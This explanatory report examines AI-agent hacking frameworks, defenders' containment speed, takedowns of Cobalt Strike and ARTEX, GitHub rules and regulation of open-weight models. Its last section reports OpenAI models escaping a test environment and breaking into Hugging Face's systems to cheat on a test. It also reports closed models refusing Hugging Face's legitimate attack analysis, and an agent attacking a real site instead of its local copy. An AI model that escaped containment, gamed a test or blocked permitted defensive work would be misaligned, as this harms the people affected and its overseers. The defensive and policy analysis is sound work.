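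Suppose every attack takes exactly three hours to gain privileged access, and an organisation whose staff work office hours notices an evening attack six hours after it starts and needs two more hours to contain it. By then, the intruder has had privileged access for five hours. If copying the valuable data takes two hours and starts immediately, the intruder finishes three hours before containment.

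A second organisation has software that locks the stolen account and isolates the machine ten minutes after the attack begins, nearly three hours before the intruder would gain privileged access.

A third organisation has people on duty all night. They notice the attack after half an hour and contain it in two hours, with half an hour to spare. They lose this margin when several attacks arrive together. The table assumes that both human teams have two responders, each handling one attack at a time, and that all the attacks start at once.

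| Simultaneous attacks | Office-hours team: last attack contained | Night team: last attack contained | Attacks that beat the night team | Automatic system: last attack contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 0 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 0 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 4.5 hours | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 16 hours | 10.5 hours | 8 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 26 hours | 20.5 hours | 18 | 10 minutes |

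The office-hours team loses to every attack, however many there are. The night team handles the first two attacks well, then falls further behind with every two more. The same problem arises when the attacks are spread across organisations, as when one operator attacks twenty clients of a response company that has two free specialists.

The automatic column is too optimistic, because no system recognises every attack. If the system misses 10%, two of the twenty attacks get through. The night team can contain at most two in time, and only if it notices them and isn't busy with something else. Automation may therefore help most by reducing the number of attacks to a level that people can handle.

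Faster attacks would make it even harder for people to respond. Cairn's shortest operation took 20 minutes, less time than this night team needs to notice a problem.

### What the agencies advise

Because the attackers' techniques are familiar, CISA's alert of 30 November (to which Canada's cyber agency contributed) and the FBI's notice of 5 December mostly recommend long-standing precautions. The main change is how quickly organisations need to act.

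| Asymmetry | Advice |
|---|---|
| An attacker needs only one way in | CISA: take systems off the internet where possible, limit what each account can reach, and divide the network. FBI: start with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems |
| A defender can test the network first | FBI: list every exposed application and run automated tests before attackers do |
| Patching is slow | CISA: patch the riskiest flaws first, and consider removing a system that has no patch yet |
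| Automated attacks are noisy but fast | CISA: watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools, and choose people in advance to carry out tested containment steps. FBI: revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically |

The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials, which programs use to identify themselves to each other, with ones that expire quickly and allow only a specific task. An agent can try a stolen credential within seconds, but one that expires after 15 minutes leaves little time to find out what else it gives access to.

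Defenders' own agents need limits too. The FBI says an internal AI tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, must not be able to make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval. This restriction would prevent much of the damage that instructions hidden in a message could cause.

On 30 November, the FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift, which runs until 1 March in all 55 of its field offices. It covers six problems: the speed of attacks, stolen software credentials, tampered updates, impersonation, AI tools connected to sensitive systems, and outages that disable recovery systems. Sanders (2026), in *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*, reports that the campaign also aims to get victims to contact the bureau sooner, since many wait until the attack is over. Early reports could help defenders most when an attacker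 has many targets, because a warning from the first victim can protect the others.

CISA advises organisations to install updates promptly, while Countershift recommends checking them first in case an attacker has tampered with one. Each check gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw that the update fixes. A hospital might install an urgent fix for an exposed web server the same day but spend longer testing an update to the system that holds its drug charts.

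Switzerland recently confirmed its first attacks by AI agents on companies and critical infrastructure, according to *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026).

### When containment does the damage

Automatic containment will sometimes cut off the wrong person. Suppose a hospital's systems record 100,000 logins a month and the software wrongly blocks one in a thousand, or 100 a month. If each false lockout takes half an hour of work to fix at $60 an hour, the hospital loses $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. If a serious break-in would cost $1,000,000, the software pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 3.6 percentage points.

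Money is a poor measure of the harm if defensive software isolates a server that nurses need to check a dose. An attacker could also trigger containment on purpose, for example by entering wrong passwords until the software locks out hospital staff.

Lists of suspicious internet addresses carry a similar risk. The FBI published 102 addresses with its December notice but told organisations to check them before blocking any, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an attacker's old one may now belong to a harmless service.

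Defenders can sensibly divide decisions between software and people by how much harm a mistake would do. Software can suspend an ordinary account at once, because a person can restore it in minutes. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, tells organisations to decide beforehand who can approve any response that could interrupt an essential service. Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour. A hospital that has already named the person who can approve this and rehearsed the step could save most of that hour.

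### Who is likely to gain and lose

Well-staffed firms are in the best position to gain because they can test their own code, watch their networks at night and pay for strong models. Many security executives already had new budgets and their boards' support by August, according to Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026), though they were unsure whether to spend the money on attack simulations, searches for flaws or rewards for outside researchers. But large firms also have more systems for an agent to attack. Cairn's operators created administrator accounts at a semiconductor company even though it presumably had a security team.

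Small organisations will probably lose in the short term, because they have become worth attacking but few can respond at night. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes security specialists who describe rural hospitals and water utilities with a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. At a water utility, whoever gets a warning at 2 a.m. may also have to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water supply. One specialist expects demand and pay for experienced staff to rise sharply, which would make it even harder for small hospitals to afford them.

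The specialists' main proposal is that the federal government fund regional response teams and round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. In the timing example, that would move a clinic from the office-hours column to the night column. But a shared team could still fall behind if one campaign hit many of the operators it serves at once, so it would also need automatic containment.

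Public bodies have been losing so far. Greig lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others. Some of these may not have involved agents, and CISA would not say how many federal agencies had suffered agent attacks. Otto reports links to ARTEX in the breaches at the Treasury and the CIA. Governments hold information that both spies and criminals want, and they can't easily shut down a service that citizens depend on. National agencies can call on CISA and the FBI for help, but a small town may have little more than the published advice.

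Open-source maintainers now get better reports, some with patches attached, but handling them takes a lot of time. Defenders' long-term advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on maintainers' work, because attackers can still use a flaw that defenders have found until someone fixes it. If volunteers can't keep up with the reports, better tools for finding flaws could leave everyone who uses their software, including the hospital, more exposed.

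## Can developers and code-hosting sites limit misuse once a tool is public?

Developers have the most control over a tool before they release it. Once it is public, they and code-hosting sites can stop improving it and make it harder to find, but they can't take it back from people who already have a copy. Two developers withdrew offensive frameworks in autumn 2026, and copies of both stayed online. Fortra, which sells the hacking tool Cobalt Strike, did much better against unlicensed copies, partly because it owns the product.

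### The dispute over publishing hacking tools

Security specialists were arguing about whether to publish software flaws long before language models existed. In the 1990s, some researchers adopted full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw, often with a working exploit. They complained that software makers ignored private reports and fixed flaws only once customers knew about them. A common compromise is coordinated disclosure, where the researcher tells the maker first and publishes when a fix is ready or a deadline passes.

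H. D. Moore's release of Metasploit in 2003 extended the argument from single flaws to whole tools. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that simulates how hackers break into a network, followed in 2012. Hackers have widely used pirated copies of it, according to Martin (2026) in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*.

People who favour publishing exploits argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. An administrator who has installed a patch can run the exploit to check that the patch works. A public exploit also puts pressure on a software maker that would rather delay a fix.

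Opponents reply that publication saves attackers the work of building their own tools. Writing a reliable exploit takes skill, but once one is public, people who could never have written it can use it. In the Ivanti Sentry case, attackers used the published exploit within a day.

Agent frameworks weaken the argument that publication forces repairs. An exploit for one flaw puts pressure on one company, which can patch it. ARTEX looks for weak passwords, forgotten servers and old software at any organisation its user chooses, and no single company can fix all of those. The argument about testing still holds, since a hospital can use ARTEX to test its own network. Downloading a framework would save some work for a group like GTG-1002, which built its own software around Claude, and would give a beginner something they couldn't have built.

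### The campaign against unlicensed Cobalt Strike

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (April 2023) announced legal and technical action with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information. The action targeted old versions of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool, and "cracked" copies, which run without a valid licence. Britain's National Crime Agency says investigators found illicit copies in cases involving the Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti attacks.

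The partners looked for servers running Cobalt Strike, checked whether each copy was licensed, and sent takedown notices to the companies hosting unlicensed ones. They automated much of this work. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) largely credits the automation with reducing attackers' "dwell time" to less than a week in the United States.

Police forces joined the campaign for a week of coordinated action in June 2024. They and their partners acted against 690 unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of the copies (86%) were offline by the end of the week. The campaign also seized more than 200 malicious domains and redirected their traffic, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. By March 2025, Fortra counted 80% fewer unauthorised copies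 in circulation.

That is a large fall, but the figure covers copies of only one product, and the company that sells the product did the counting. A criminal who switched to another tool would lower the count without carrying out fewer attacks. In December 2026, *Cobalt Strike revokes all licenses after hack* (Cimpanu, 2026) still described Cobalt Strike as one of the most popular offensive frameworks among both security teams and attackers.

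A licence made this campaign much easier. Fortra could object to a cracked copy without proving that anyone had used it in an attack, because the copy was illegal. It also knew its customers and had a commercial reason to pay for years of enforcement. Copies of open-source code are normally legal, so a hosting company that finds ARTEX on a customer's server has to judge what the customer is doing with it.

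Fortra's response to a recent break-in shows that licensing can limit misuse, but only partly. After detecting the intrusion on 30 November 2026, Fortra revoked every Cobalt Strike licence and released a new version. Harrison (2026) explains in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* that this version works the same but rejects the old licences. No developer of free code could revoke access this way. But the revocation affects only new installations. Existing ones keep working on their old keys until their owners update, which criminals have no reason to do.

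Legitimate customers had no working download server for more than a week. Licensing can also shut out defenders deliberately. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) relays a comment that welcomes the takedowns but criticises Cobalt Strike's previous owners for restricting purchases by security companies, which build the products that are supposed to detect the tool.

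### ARTEX after its withdrawal

Cox reports that Autumn-27, in a statement on the withdrawal of ARTEX on 8 October, denied any connection with the attackers and said ARTEX would become closed-source and get no more updates.

The security company Intezer later searched crawl data from 1 June to 24 November for ARTEX consoles. It found 8,427, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

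Withdrawing ARTEX didn't keep it from people who wanted it. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, at least nine times as many stars as the original collected in its first ten weeks. Other developers published renamed versions, such as ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro.

The Hacker News says that removing ARTEX's code backfired. The figures can't establish that, because nobody knows how use would have grown if the code had stayed up.

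The number of consoles was already growing fast before the withdrawal. The crawl found 831 from that period, and nearly all of them must have appeared in September and early October. If the number of new consoles had doubled each week from ten at the end of August, the total would have reached about 840 by 8 October, with 320 added in the last full week. Actual growth may have been less regular, but this pattern fits the total well enough to show how much any estimate of the withdrawal's effect depends on the growth assumed without it. After the withdrawal, new consoles averaged about 1,100 a week.

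| If ARTEX had stayed on GitHub | New consoles per week | Implied effect of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops at once | 320 | More than triples new installations |
| Growth levels off where it actually did | 1,100 | None |
| The weekly figure doubles three more times, then levels off | 2,560 | Cuts new installations by more than half |

Publicity also complicates the comparison. A large audience learned from CrowdStrike's reports and the FBI's notice that ARTEX existed and worked. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's notice, the English translation was gaining a new fork about every two minutes. Some of the people forking it may have been criminals, but others were probably defenders who wanted to see the tool being used against them.

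A framework that stayed on GitHub might serve as a comparison. The same crawl found far fewer consoles for ARTEX's rivals, but the totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low because some of their consoles were online before the crawl data began, and neither framework had ARTEX's sudden fame.

The totals probably also overstate the number of separate installations. The median console was reachable for only eight days, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. According to TechRadar, the security company Censys had earlier counted 1,465 machines with exposed consoles, but about 650 of them belonged to two groups of identically configured servers, leaving roughly 815 distinct installations.

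### Why people keep sharing it

In *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) interviewed several people who still distribute ARTEX on GitHub about requests to take it down. The title quotes one refusal. The headline of Cox's longer article, "The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere", implies that removing one more copy would achieve nothing.

Deleting one obscure fork makes almost no difference to an attacker, who can find another in a minute. But if everyone who hosts a copy leaves it up for that reason, even the most prominent copies stay available. Removing the English translation, which has 18,500 stars, would have inconvenienced more people than removing a thousand forks that nobody visits. The translation is easy to find, looks trustworthy, and reaches people who would struggle with the Chinese original. About 19% of the consoles with a readable title used the English version.

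Withdrawal may matter more in the long run, because a framework needs maintenance as models change, tools stop working and defenders learn to recognise old versions. Autumn-27 no longer does that maintenance for attackers. Whether this slows attackers down depends on the forks' developers, some of whom are already adding to the code.

### ThreatBook closes CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and ended the open version on 26 November. In its announcement, ThreatBook cites attackers' growing use of such tools and says it has permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites. A closed edition with more features, available only to verified businesses, replaces the open version.

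*ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal and that independent forks are still available. The code had clearly spread, but the fork count is a poor measure of use, because many people fork a project and never run it, while others download the code without forking it.

This case is an even weaker test than ARTEX. CyberStrikeAI had been public since at least the FortiGate attacks early in the year, so attackers had plenty of time to copy it. The withdrawal is also too recent for a before-and-after comparison. ThreatBook also has a commercial interest in the withdrawal, because a free version competes with the one it sells. The safety reason may still be true, but an owner without a paid edition might have decided differently.

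Before the withdrawal, the project's page carried a notice telling people to use CyberStrikeAI only on systems they owned or had permission to test. Attackers ignored it. Such a notice can do little more than remind an honest beginner to get permission.

### What GitHub allows

Autumn-27 and ThreatBook removed their own projects. GitHub could have acted first, but its rules generally allow this kind of code.

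The rules date from a dispute that began in March 2021, when GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for flaws that attackers were then using in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Many critics accused GitHub of protecting its parent company, Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. GitHub replied that its existing policy barred exploits for flaws under active attack.

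GitHub then asked researchers for comments on new rules. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) distinguished actively harmful content, which GitHub bans, from "at-rest" code that supports research, which it welcomes. In the final version, set out in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use code, which serves both defence and attack, and assumes that its authors mean well.

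GitHub still prohibits using the site to directly support an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, such as data loss or downtime. One example is malware that fetches its next component from a GitHub page. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use code too, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It treats full removal as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and lets authors appeal. It says it doesn't aim to remove every copy from the site.

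These rules work much better for exploits than for agent frameworks. A login requirement can stop malware on a victim's machine from downloading a file automatically. But ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server, so the victim's machine never needs to fetch it from GitHub, and the attacker can log in with a free account. GitHub could change its rules to cover frameworks that attackers use widely, but it would then have to decide whether to apply them to Metasploit and many other tools that defenders depend on.

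Enforcement still causes disputes. In October 2026, GitHub reportedly removed the archive of vx-underground, a group that collects malware and papers about it for researchers. A restriction would fit GitHub's rules if malware was fetching files from the archive, but if the archive only stored samples for study, removal would be hard to reconcile with GitHub's promise to welcome at-rest code. In another case, GitHub banned the account of Nightmare Eclipse, and GitLab did the same days later. The hosts of OpenSourceMalware connect the episode with a pattern of poor relations between outside researchers and the security team at Microsoft, GitHub's owner, so the old suspicion of Microsoft persists.

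### Removing servers instead of code

The Cobalt Strike campaign succeeded mainly by taking servers offline. Companies that rent out servers could try this with ARTEX, whose consoles are easy to recognise because every build, including the translated and renamed versions, uses the same browser-tab icon.

Takedowns would need to be fast. If identifying a console, checking it and notifying the host takes a week, the median console will be reachable for only one more day. Operators who keep consoles online longer would be easier to catch, and 1,458 consoles stayed reachable for 30 days or more. Attackers can also change the icon or hide the console behind a firewall, and a campaign of takedowns would encourage them to do both.

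Hosts would also need a way to avoid shutting down legitimate testers. They could start with the 155 machines on which Censys found ARTEX together with other tools common in attacks. They could ask the customers using them for proof that their targets have agreed to a test, such as the contract a legitimate tester should have.

### What a developer can decide before release

Before release, a developer still has several options besides publishing everything or nothing.

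| Choice | Cost to legitimate users | How attackers can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | None at first, though they may face more attacks | They don't need to |
| A delay, with defenders first | Everyone outside the early group has to wait | Obtain a leaked copy, or wait |
| Leaving out the most dangerous parts | Tests are less realistic, and findings may be harder to confirm | Rebuild the missing parts or take them from another tool |
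| Built-in limits on targets | Extra work to prove ownership, especially for consultants | Remove the check from open code |
| Gated access | Applications, delays and wrongful rejections | Steal an account, deceive the reviewers or use an open alternative |

Delaying a tool's public release helps only if defenders use the extra time. A developer could let the maintainers of widely used software run a new framework for three months and fix what it finds before anyone else gets it. But curl's maintainers already struggle with the reports they receive, so a head start without extra labour might only add to their backlog. A rival may also publish a similar tool in the meantime.

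Developers can limit misuse by leaving out parts that are hard to rebuild, such as Incalmo's high-level tasks, without which every model failed. But the ability to prove that a flaw is real saves defenders many hours of checking, so removing it would hurt them badly. Features for hiding from security software or attacking hundreds of organisations at once are much less useful to a hospital that tests its own network. Removing the hiding features would still hurt professional testers who imitate skilled intruders, and attackers could try to write replacements with a coding agent.

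Users can easily remove limits on targets from open-source tools such as T3MP3ST, but these limits still help prevent accidents. In November 2026, a security researcher told an AI agent to attack a local copy of Hex.pm, a site that distributes software packages, but the agent ran its exploits against the real site. The researcher told Hex.pm's staff within an hour of the first exploit, according to Cimpanu. A framework that blocked every address except the local copy would probably have prevented this, because the researcher had no reason to disable the block.

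A stronger check would require the owner of a target to publish a code on it, as website owners already do to prove they control a domain. In a hosted service, users couldn't delete that check. But the hospital might not be able to put the code on a scanner that its supplier controls.

### Access for vetted defenders

Gated access restricts who can use a tool without reducing what the tool can do. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and the company runs a verification programme for security work with its other models. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, reduces refusals for verified users on defensive tasks.

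Any vetting process will admit some attackers and reject some defenders. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 20 of them attackers, and the reviewers reject 90% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders. Two attackers get in and 98 defenders are shut out. If stricter rules reject 95% of the attackers and 30% of the defenders, one attacker gets in and 294 defenders are shut out. These numbers are illustrative. Small organisations and independent researchers would probably make up many of the rejections, because they have fewer documents to prove what they do.

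Vetting works better for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for software that customers install. If an attacker gets into OpenAI's programme, OpenAI can still notice and close the account. With installed software, a single leaked copy can spread beyond the developer's control. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike circulated for years even though Fortra sold it under licence, and the new CyberStrikeAI could leak the same way if ThreatBook's customers install it on their own machines. Attackers still have forks of the old version, so ThreatBook's vetting can protect only what it adds from now on.

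Restricting access to a model limits misuse only temporarily, because open-weight models match its capabilities within months. After that, the restrictions stop few determined attackers. Defenders benefit most from those months if the organisations with the best access repair software that others rely on.

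## How do governments treat open models and hacking agents?

Governments can compel people to limit misuse, which developers and hosting sites otherwise do by choice. The law can apply to the attack, the tool or the model, and it is strictest about the attack. Nearly every country punishes computer break-ins, whatever software the intruder used. Laws on hacking tools mostly spare open-source code that its author offers for security testing. By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned the publication of model weights, while China was drafting controls that could limit it.

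### Punishing the attack

The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which about 80 countries have joined. Articles 2 to 5 require them to outlaw unauthorized access to computers, unauthorized interception of data, and unauthorized interference with data or systems.

These offences all require intent, which a court can find only in a person. The Cairn operators clearly had intent, since they typed in their targets' addresses. A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent against the researcher whose agent attacked the real Hex.pm site, because the researcher had told it to attack a local copy. The site's owners might still sue for carelessness.

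Catching attackers is a bigger problem than the wording of the law. Investigators often can't identify the person behind an agent, and hackers who work for a government have little to fear from its police. Even successful cases can take years. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that two members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers, received prison sentences in Britain in July 2026 for their part in a 2024 hack of Transport for London. Slow and rare punishment keeps the expected penalty, r, low in the earlier inequality for when an attack is worthwhile.

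### Article 6 and hacking tools

Article 6 of the convention covers the tools. Someone commits an offence under it only if three conditions hold:

1. Somebody designed or adapted the program primarily for committing one of the offences in Articles 2 to 5.
2. The accused made, sold, obtained, distributed or possessed it without any right to do so.
3. The accused intended that it would serve to commit such an offence.

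The article also excludes people who act for other purposes, such as authorised testing or protecting a system. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought that would be too hard for prosecutors to prove. They settled on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

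The table applies these conditions to people who might handle an open agent framework.

| Person | Is the program primarily for crime? | Criminal intent? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital tester who downloads ARTEX | Open to dispute | No | No offence |
| A developer who publishes a framework for testing | Open to dispute | Hard to prove | Prosecution unlikely |
| Someone who adds features for hiding from security software and sells the result on a criminal forum | Probably | Probably | A strong case |
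| An intruder with a modified copy of Cairn | Probably, because of the changes | Yes | An offence in addition to the break-in |

National laws on supplying hacking tools differ. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want that. Someone in Britain who kept sharing ARTEX after reading the FBI's notice would therefore face more legal risk than Article 6 alone suggests. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, interpreted a similar offence in 2009 as excluding dual-use tools.

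China hasn't joined the convention, but its criminal law punishes people who supply tools made specifically for breaking into computers, or who supply other tools knowing the recipient will use them to break in. Chinese rules from 2021 also forbid publishing tools made specifically to exploit software flaws in ways that endanger networks. A developer in China who publishes an offensive framework therefore has good legal reasons to stress that it is for authorised testing.

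### Wassenaar and intrusion software

Export controls can restrict a tool regardless of what its supplier intends. About 40 countries, not including China, coordinate their controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement. They added "intrusion software" to their control list in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

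The members define intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. They controlled the systems that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They chose not to control the software itself, because the owner of an infected phone might then have needed a licence to take the phone abroad.

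Security researchers objected that this described much of their ordinary work. The US Commerce Department received more than 250 comments on the version it proposed in 2015. Under that proposal, a researcher who found a flaw might have needed a licence to send the proof to a foreign software maker, and a multinational company might have needed one to discuss an attack with its own staff abroad. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

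The members revised the text in December 2017. The controls on technical knowledge no longer apply to reporting vulnerabilities or responding to incidents, and the software control now covers "command and control" of intrusion software instead of any communication with it. The US rules took effect in March 2022, with an exception for most routine security work.

A closed framework that writes exploits and directs hacked machines could well need a licence under these rules. But the arrangement exempts software in the public domain, meaning anything that anyone may pass on. A British company might need a licence to sell a closed version of ARTEX to one vetted customer in Brazil, even though anyone can share the open version worldwide without one. The rules therefore restrict the more cautious way of distributing the tool. They also leave out general-purpose frameworks such as Hermes Agent,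 because these were not specially designed for intrusion.

### The United States: encouragement and a voluntary test

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify limits, but wanted the government to be ready to act if the evidence changed. This was two years before ARTEX appeared, when open models were much weaker at hacking.

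The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required export licences for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only if the models were closed, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally dropped it in November 2026. The government never enforced the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

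The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models and lets developers decide whether to publish weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, contrasted this with the previous year, when Washington was debating a ban.

The government then applied its harshest restriction to two closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their security safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lawfare calls this the first American export control on an AI model and notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a foreigner's question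 counts as an export, which lawyers still disagree about.

The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That is doubtful for open models, since none matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests until Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the order showed how quickly a government can stop people from using a closed model.

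Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for vetting the security risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open models. Outsiders can't easily check this. By mid-October, the White House had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration has made a separate, non-public agreement on testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

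Congress has gone no further than the White House. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). A shutdown order would work for a model on its developer's servers but not for weights on an intruder's machine. California lawmakers faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a safety bill. They limited its shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but the governor vetoed the bill.

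The restrictions Congress has passed apply only to the government's own purchases and systems, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. For example, a defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

### The European Union: where the open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are prohibited, high-risk or required to tell people they are dealing with AI. A framework for testing networks probably falls into none of these categories. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but according to its preamble, parts used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

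The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers normally have to write documentation explaining how a model works, both for regulators and for companies that build on it. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt, although it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that requires large users to agree to separate terms doesn't qualify. Sharma reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate with Moonshot, so K3 may not be exempt.

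The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × T

where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens in its training text. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. One that uses 100 billion and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Both examples are illustrative. Since many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, a very large model can still fall below the line. The Commission can then classify it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

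In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether the model is open or closed. The EU therefore comes much closer than the United States to requiring safety tests for open-weight models. A voluntary code of practice that the European Commission supports lists helping people carry out cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

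The duties also cover foreign developers who offer a model in the EU. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can order a developer to withdraw a model, but that wouldn't delete the copies people already have. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model usually takes on none of these duties. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

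### China: controls on weights but not on services

China's position matters most for the supply of strong open models, since the leading ones come from Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce led meetings in July 2026 about limiting foreign access to both open and closed models. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

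Two of the draft's AI entries concern hacking. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It is unclear how these rules would apply to a general-purpose model. GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack, but so can other strong coding models. If officials applied the ban to every model that can do this, Chinese companies could hardly publish a leading model again.

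Early signs suggest a narrower reading of the proposal. Companies must register certain exports while the list is unfinished, and on 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies can continue doing business "as usual". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the proposal.

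AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through an online service. An intruder could therefore keep using DeepSeek's own service, where the company can at least close the account, but the hospital could no longer run a new Chinese model on its own machines.

### Who wants restrictions, and who doesn't

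Most large technology companies oppose broad limits on open weights. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published a joint letter arguing that open models lower costs, increase competition and let organisations keep control of their data (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). They accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but said defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar case to lawmakers in December, emphasising lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

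An incident at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gives the defensive argument some support. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Vetted access to a closed model might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to share that data with the model's provider.

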